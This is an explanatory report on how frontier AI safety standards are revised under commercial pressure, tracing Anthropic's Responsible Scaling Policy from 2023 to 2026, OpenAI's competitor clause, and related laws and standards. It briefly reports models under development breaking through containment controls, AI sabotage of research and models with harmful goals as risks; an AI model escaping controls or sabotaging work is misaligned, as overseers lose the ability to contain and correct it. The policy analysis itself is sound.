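# How AI Safety Standards Are Revised Under Economic and Competitive Pressure

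## What AI safety standards are and how they are changed

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for how a company tests, protects, releases or uses an AI system. Companies set some of these requirements for themselves, and others come from legislatures and technical standards bodies. The strictest apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers and governments worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer networks, or could escape human control.

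The rules are new and change often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy of this type in September 2023. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of such policies and found that twelve developers had one, and that seven of the twelve had already issued at least two versions. A tightening is a change that requires a developer to do more, or to do it sooner, and a relaxation is one that lets a developer do less than before. The direction of a change does not reveal its cause, since a developer can drop a test because it costs too much or because it turned out to measure nothing useful.

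### Three kinds of standard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that many of the measures in such frameworks are voluntary. The company that wrote a framework can also rewrite it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the revision procedures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, none of which gives a regulator or outside expert a vote. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides on changes after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy,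 the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with a separate trust. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them.

Laws bind developers whether they agree or not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Changing the statute requires a new bill, which both houses of the legislature must pass and the governor must sign. An executive order is much easier to undo, because a president can revoke it alone. A developer can also change what SB 53 requires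 of it without a new bill, by amending its framework, because the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Technical standards turn a law's general duties into requirements an auditor can check. A law may oblige a company to manage the risks of its AI. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations, specifies risk assessments at planned intervals, written records and internal audits. Committees of experts draft ISO standards, and national standards bodies vote on them and review them at least every five years. Companies that will later have to meet a standard can send experts to these committees. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework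 itself and takes public comments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds detail to part of the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers to assess serious risks, and the code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The three kinds of standards depend on one another. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the European code. It lists ISO 42001 and the NIST framework among its influences. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. Material updates go to a board committee, and the company commits to publishing the changes with justifications within 30 days.

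### The if-then form

Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise known as an "if-then commitment". As Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and, if necessary, delay release or further development until it does. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability. An evaluation, which is a test or set of tests, shows whether a model is near that threshold. The "then" is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter against misuse or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

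For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. The testers use the most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the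 threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or work by outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have strong security controls in place, and it must have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted customers. A second report describes the safeguards and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

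Not every framework has all of these parts. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

The Carnegie Endowment paper presents the conditional form as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who doubt the danger can expect to pay for little beyond the tests. A developer therefore makes the promise when it requires little, and has to act on it later, when a capable and commercially valuable model is close to the threshold. Pressure to revise the standard should be greatest when it begins to restrict what the developer can do. Several companies have reached that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off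 early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Ways to revise a standard

The most visible way to revise a standard is to move a threshold. Some legal thresholds count the calculations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A legislature that moved from the lower figure to the higher would exempt every model in between. A threshold can also become vaguer without clearly moving. Google DeepMind's framework once described a dangerous level of AI research ability as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", which gives outsiders no specific baseline to measure against.

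Other revisions keep the threshold but weaken the duties that apply once it is reached. A developer can change "will" to "may". Stelling and colleagues found that the same Google DeepMind revision replaced a promise that testing would update the company's safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough) with a statement that the case may change if the company deems it necessary. Revisions can also narrow a standard to cover fewer models, companies or risks. Lawmakers can postpone when a duty begins, as the European Union did with part of its AI Act. They can also cut enforcement by lowering fines or giving the regulator fewer staff, or repeal the rule altogether.

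Redefining a term is harder to notice because the rule's wording stays the same. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the risks in scope include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If a rule changed from the second definition to the first, it would no longer cover a disaster that killed 500 people. The baseline year matters for a similar reason in OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares models with the tools of 2021. If the comparison were with the current year's tools, better AI tools would raise the baseline, and a model would need to be more dangerous each year to count as High.

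Zhu turned distinctions like these into a coding scheme. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what consequence follows. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers the share to 48%. One researcher did the coding with the help of language models, and no second person repeated it independently. Still, the results suggest that developers often add new commitments while weakening old ones, so a longer framework is not necessarily stricter.

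A standard can be applied less strictly without any change to its text. Testers can spend less time drawing out what a model can do, a committee can read a borderline result as a pass, and a regulator can stop inspecting. The texts leave room for this. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, which is sensible when tests are imperfect but is hard for outsiders to check. A developer also has a reason to judge that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would mean expensive safeguards or a late release. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes.

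### Economic reasons and new evidence

A revision is economically driven if it is made because of what the standard costs or because rivals do not bear the same cost. It is evidence-driven if it is made because of new information about the danger or about how well a safeguard works. A revision made only because a test turned out to cost twice as much as expected is economically driven, since the new information is about the standard's price.

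In one hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires six weeks of outside testing before it releases any model above its threshold for biological risk. A rival releases a similar model after one week of tests. Two months later, the developer cuts its requirement to one week and says the reason is that its testing process has matured.

In the other case, a developer requires human reviewers to check every conversation that its filters flag as a possible request for help with a biological weapon. To compare the reviewers with a new automated classifier, it pays outside specialists to send thousands of disguised dangerous requests. The reviewers miss one in fifty and the classifier misses one in a thousand, so the developer ends human review. Both changes remove a requirement and save money. Four questions help to distinguish them.

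| Question | Shorter outside testing | End of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation name a finding newer than the old standard? | No, it refers only to a mature process | Yes, the miss rates from the trial |
| Would the change have happened had costs and rivals stayed the same? | Probably not; six weeks stood until the rival's release | Probably; the classifier catches more at any price |
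| Could the same review have moved the standard the other way? | No; managers asked only how to shorten testing | Yes; the trial plan called for a second reviewer if the classifier did worse |
| Who decided, and what did they stand to gain? | The launch team, whose bonuses depend on the release date | A safety committee with no stake in the launch |

None of the four questions is decisive alone. A developer that has already decided to relax a rule can usually find a recent study to cite. Nobody can observe what would have happened if rivals had behaved differently, so an answer to the second question has to rely on timing, internal documents, or whether developers under less pressure made the same change. The third question is often the easiest for an outsider to answer, provided the terms of the review are public. The fourth deserves less weight because almost everyone who revises a company's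 framework works for the company and gains from its success, and people with an interest in the outcome can still be right about the evidence.

Many revisions have both economic and safety-related reasons. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave two justifications for its 2026 revision: rivals had not matched its commitments, and the old text gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The first is economic in the sense used here, while the second is closer to a lesson about whether the standard worked. A rival's conduct can also bear on both kinds of reason. Suppose a competitor releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. A careful developer that keeps strict safeguards now loses customers, and its safeguards prevent less harm because an attacker can use the other model. A fall in marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds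 to what already exists, is a real finding about danger even though competition produced it. The useful evidence in such a case is whether the developer measured the fall before it relaxed the rule, and whether it would restore the rule if the competitor's model disappeared.

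## Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it promised to stop training new models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and said that a rival's dangerous model would not excuse its own. Since February 2026 the policy has contained no general promise to pause, and Anthropic's most demanding commitments depend on what other developers do. Competition explains part of that change. Anthropic also learned from two and a half years of applying the policy that its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous.

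### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a set of abilities with the safeguards they require. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be of much practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

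Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security that would probably keep out criminals and terrorists and would make stealing the model expensive even for a state. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic did not meet one of these requirements, it would pause training or delay the release.

Anthropic's testing schedule was supposed to catch a dangerous model in time. The company would test whenever a model's "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while the model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that barely passed one round of tests should therefore still be below that level after the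 fourfold growth allowed before the next.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help in the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards did not count as one. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain its case publicly as far as possible. In a 2023 footnote, it considered and rejected the marginal-risk argument, writing that just because other developers' language models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". To avoid a "race to the bottom", it excluded those models from the baseline against which it measured risk.

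### Looser tests and a broader exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the central promise but loosened the testing rules. It lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic would now make an overall case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic's explanation from the time is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). A review of the first year had found that one round of tests finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area did not establish the sixfold margin. The company concluded that the short interval had favoured frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. The revision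 was at least partly evidence-driven, since these lessons concern how well the tests worked, but it also relieved Anthropic of rules it had just failed to meet in full.

The same version replaced the emergency exception, which had required a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe, with a much wider one that a careless competitor could trigger. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, trace the change to October 2024, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. In return, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become,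 including its own, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. From then on the pause commitment was conditional, although many people continued to read it as a firm promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, tightened the rules by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. It also dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. Anthropic said dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

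Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new text excluded every "sophisticated insider", meaning any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, as well as all insiders working for a state. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff, and defending against trusted engineers is among the harder parts of the work.

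Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which would more likely result from a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This may be correct, but Anthropic cited no new finding and could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. The timing suggests that the company faced the difficulty of meeting the stricter reading only when the standard was about to take effect. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that some people had understood the goal as stopping even technically skilled staff with authorised access, and that this was unrealistic in the time available.

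### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* on an interview in which chief executive Dario Amodei discussed how difficult it is to balance safety with commercial pressure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it believes the whole industry should do.

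| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI that helps expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Protection that holds against well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND Security Level 4 |
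| AI with enough access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | Security near RAND Level 4, controls on staff up to the chief executive, and strong evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

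In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, though it gives no guarantee. It expresses no such expectation in the other two, which cover the more advanced capabilities. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale up to Level 5, and Level 4 would protect against theft by states. In version 2.2, Anthropic had required security of that kind, which it called "ASL-4", for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research, and had anticipated requiring it for one that helped state weapons programmes. It had never defined ASL-4 in detail. Still, a developer that has promised to keep states out must eventually do so or stop, but it can continue without that security if it only recommends it to the industry.

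Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, so no current model lost protection. It made sabotage by AI systems a separate risk category, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and dropped a commitment to keep assessing cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these removals.

The new version added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and misuse prevention. The goals are not binding, but the company grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.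 By 2 April, Anthropic had reported meeting two goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps, and launching a research project is much easier than securing model weights against attack by a state.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0 in its announcement: its tests had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the most demanding requirements alone. The policy adds an argument about competitors.

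The evidence came mostly from biology. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

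This was a real discovery about the standard, but it does not by itself justify removing the pause. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. At the higher thresholds, inconclusive tests would therefore have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. This made the old policy more burdensome than Anthropic had anticipated, but whether the burden was worth bearing depended on the company's other reasons.

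Karnofsky's second lesson concerns the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when the result could be a pause. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but maintained that the company's actual decisions had been reasonable. In a borderline case on 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

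Another remedy for this pressure would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic adopted this only in part. Version 3.0 requires an external review of a Risk Report if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and has been significantly redacted by Anthropic in its public version. Karnofsky defends this approach by arguing that no organisation has an established record of such reviews, and that a careless reviewer with access to secret information could do harm that the company would struggle to respond to in public.

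The introduction to version 3.0 attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Because an attacker can switch to an unguarded model, a safeguard that would be valuable if every developer had it may be worth little if only one company adopts it. Anthropic adds that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that part of the reasoning was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

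Every developer can make the same marginal risk argument about the others, which was the concern behind Anthropic's footnote in 2023. The argument also fits some dangers better than others. An attacker can switch to a rival's model with weaker filters, but those filters do not reduce the harm if an AI system sabotages the research of the company that built it. Under version 3.0, when the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

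The political reason for the revision is that governments did not act as Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected its thresholds to serve as alarms that would persuade other developers and governments to act together. By 2026, it wrote, the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives competition a different weight than the official account does. He does not regard the political situation as new, and presents the revision as "first and foremost" a correction of design flaws. He also disagrees with the policy's description of the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

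Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could build the higher safeguards alone. It quoted RAND's judgment that Level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Version 3.0 mostly recommends Level 4. RAND's judgment would be decisive only if the old policy had eventually required Level 5, and Anthropic had left that open. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, making a broader case, saw no way to protect the weights against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down to a similar degree.

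This approach explicitly weighs safety benefits against the burden on the business. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome rules with modest benefits provoke a backlash and lead staff to follow the letter of a rule and neglect its purpose. The ASL-3 work offers some support for this view. The policy pushed many teams to cooperate on filters against biological misuse, and Karnofsky doubts they would have done so otherwise. But it also concentrated security work on a few measures to protect model weights, perhaps drawing effort away from ordinary security that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

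### How the default changed

In an appendix, Anthropic sets out three situations in which its rivals' conduct would change its own obligations.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
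| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

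Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival a few months behind has published nothing about its security. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had no grounds for invoking its exception, so the stronger safeguards would have stayed in force. Under version 3.0, it lacks the evidence for either of the first two situations, so neither obliges it to delay. A single careless competitor also rules out the second situation, even if all the others have excellent safeguards.

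Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Karnofsky regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, and argues that promising to pause without proof of rivals' conduct could commit the company to a sacrifice that nobody believes is useful. That worry about rigid promises is reasonable, but the appendix requires no delay in the situation that seems most likely in a close race, with capable rivals and uneven safeguards.

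Later revisions changed the balance only slightly. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three situations. It also now requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but lets it share the fully unredacted version with as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

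### The AI research threshold

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and both involve a "highly capable" model, so the promise depends on how that term is defined. The definition comes from the threshold for automating AI research. AI that speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers closer before anyone has prepared for them.

Version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. A model would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if Anthropic observed or projected two years of progress in one year, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Version 2.2 kept both thresholds unchanged and shows how Anthropic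 calculated the second. Between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35 times a year, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times.

Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and the written case that went with it. It kept the higher one in shortened form, as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either what each researcher produces or the speed of progress itself. AI might do the first without the second, because other things, such as the supply of computing power, also limit progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that the threshold refers to the speed of progress, which means a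 model has to do more before it applies.

By version 3.4 there were two ways to meet the threshold. The first required that Anthropic's models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second required the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely to follow. The normal rate was previously the average for 2018–2024. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

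If a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it steady, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic says the threshold does not apply in this case, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and steady progress may stay steady. This reasoning is coherent, but it excludes a situation in which AI already does a very large share of the work. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

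METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing (the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

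METR's estimate makes the company's expectation credible, but it does not by itself establish that Anthropic crossed the threshold, because it covers well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns AI abilities in general. Karnofsky had predicted in February that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about danger once honesty no longer triggered a pause. The November declaration fits that prediction, but METR (November 2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it had understated the acceleration. Even without the threat of a pause, Anthropic evidently still had some reason, or some tendency, to underestimate it.

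The consequences were much lighter than they would once have been. Under version 2.2, if a model dramatically accelerated research, Anthropic would have had to provide at least enough security to prevent theft by states, or else restrict its models. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold triggers the company's own list of security research, logging and alignment tests, plus external review if its reports are heavily redacted. It requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if it is behind and all the rivals ahead of it are being careful.

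### Critics and replies

The most common complaint about version 3.0 was that Anthropic had broken its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision and had included an exception for careless rivals, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Karnofsky was also surprised that critics had offered so few specific examples of who had promised what. The written exception supports Karnofsky's reading only from October 2024 onwards, because the 2023 text had no exception for ordinary competitors.

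Some commenters raised conflicts of interest. One noted that Amodei and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to gain financially when Anthropic sold shares to the public. This financial interest is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it does not show that the arguments are wrong.

Williams and Freund were more concerned about what would happen next. A developer that has promised to pause faces public backlash if it releases a model without adequate safeguards, but they thought a Risk Report admitting to high risk would not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. They thought Anthropic could make more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argued that if collective action was the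 real problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Their view nevertheless became more favourable as they studied the policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause. If the promise had stayed in the policy and Anthropic had then used its exception, it would have had a reason to understate its own contribution to the danger. They preferred an open admission. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer gave a comparable explanation of its decisions about internal models, and welcomed the commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard, which could encourage companies to improve on each other's work. The remaining weakness was that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact.

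Karnofsky gave another reason for not waiting until a pause was due. He argued that if Anthropic had invoked the exception at the last moment, other developers would have learned that they could abandon a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought pausing to raise the alarm would have been no better in the political climate of early 2026, because Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous and would have looked alarmist. He did not rule out a future pause, but would not specify the conditions in advance. Anthropic would therefore decide whether to pause when it had the most to lose, which critics had wanted a binding promise to prevent.

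The criticism reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the removal of the pause commitment in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, November 2026).

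### The delay of November 2026

Twelve days after that statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wrote that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

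All three measures made Anthropic's standards stricter in practice, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares and had commercial reasons to move quickly. They are hard to reconcile with the view that competition can only push a developer's standards down. They are also somewhat at odds with Kaplan's argument that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training, although a six-week delay sets a developer back far less than an indefinite pause. Public criticism, the company's own forecast that research would accelerate, and concern about its safeguards may all have contributed to the measures.

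The delay's direct effect on risk is probably small. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the six weeks, so much of the work that leads to more capable models did not stop. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to fix weaknesses it would otherwise have carried into a more powerful model.

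The 14-day wait targets self-accelerating research more directly, because it delays the use of each new model in building the next. Amodei presented it as an experiment. Unless Anthropic writes the wait into its policy, the company can end it without the board approval that policy changes require.

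## OpenAI and the other developers: competitor clauses and unannounced changes

OpenAI paused training on some of its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, after models under development had broken through the controls meant to contain them. It did not change its written policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework, which dates from April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI became stricter in practice even though its policy had become looser in several respects. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft have also loosened commitments in their frameworks, and readers who relied on the developers' own summaries would have missed many of the changes.

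### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published a "beta" version of its framework in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. The second version contains a competitor clause, a provision that makes a developer's requirements depend on what its rivals do. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce that risk.

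OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

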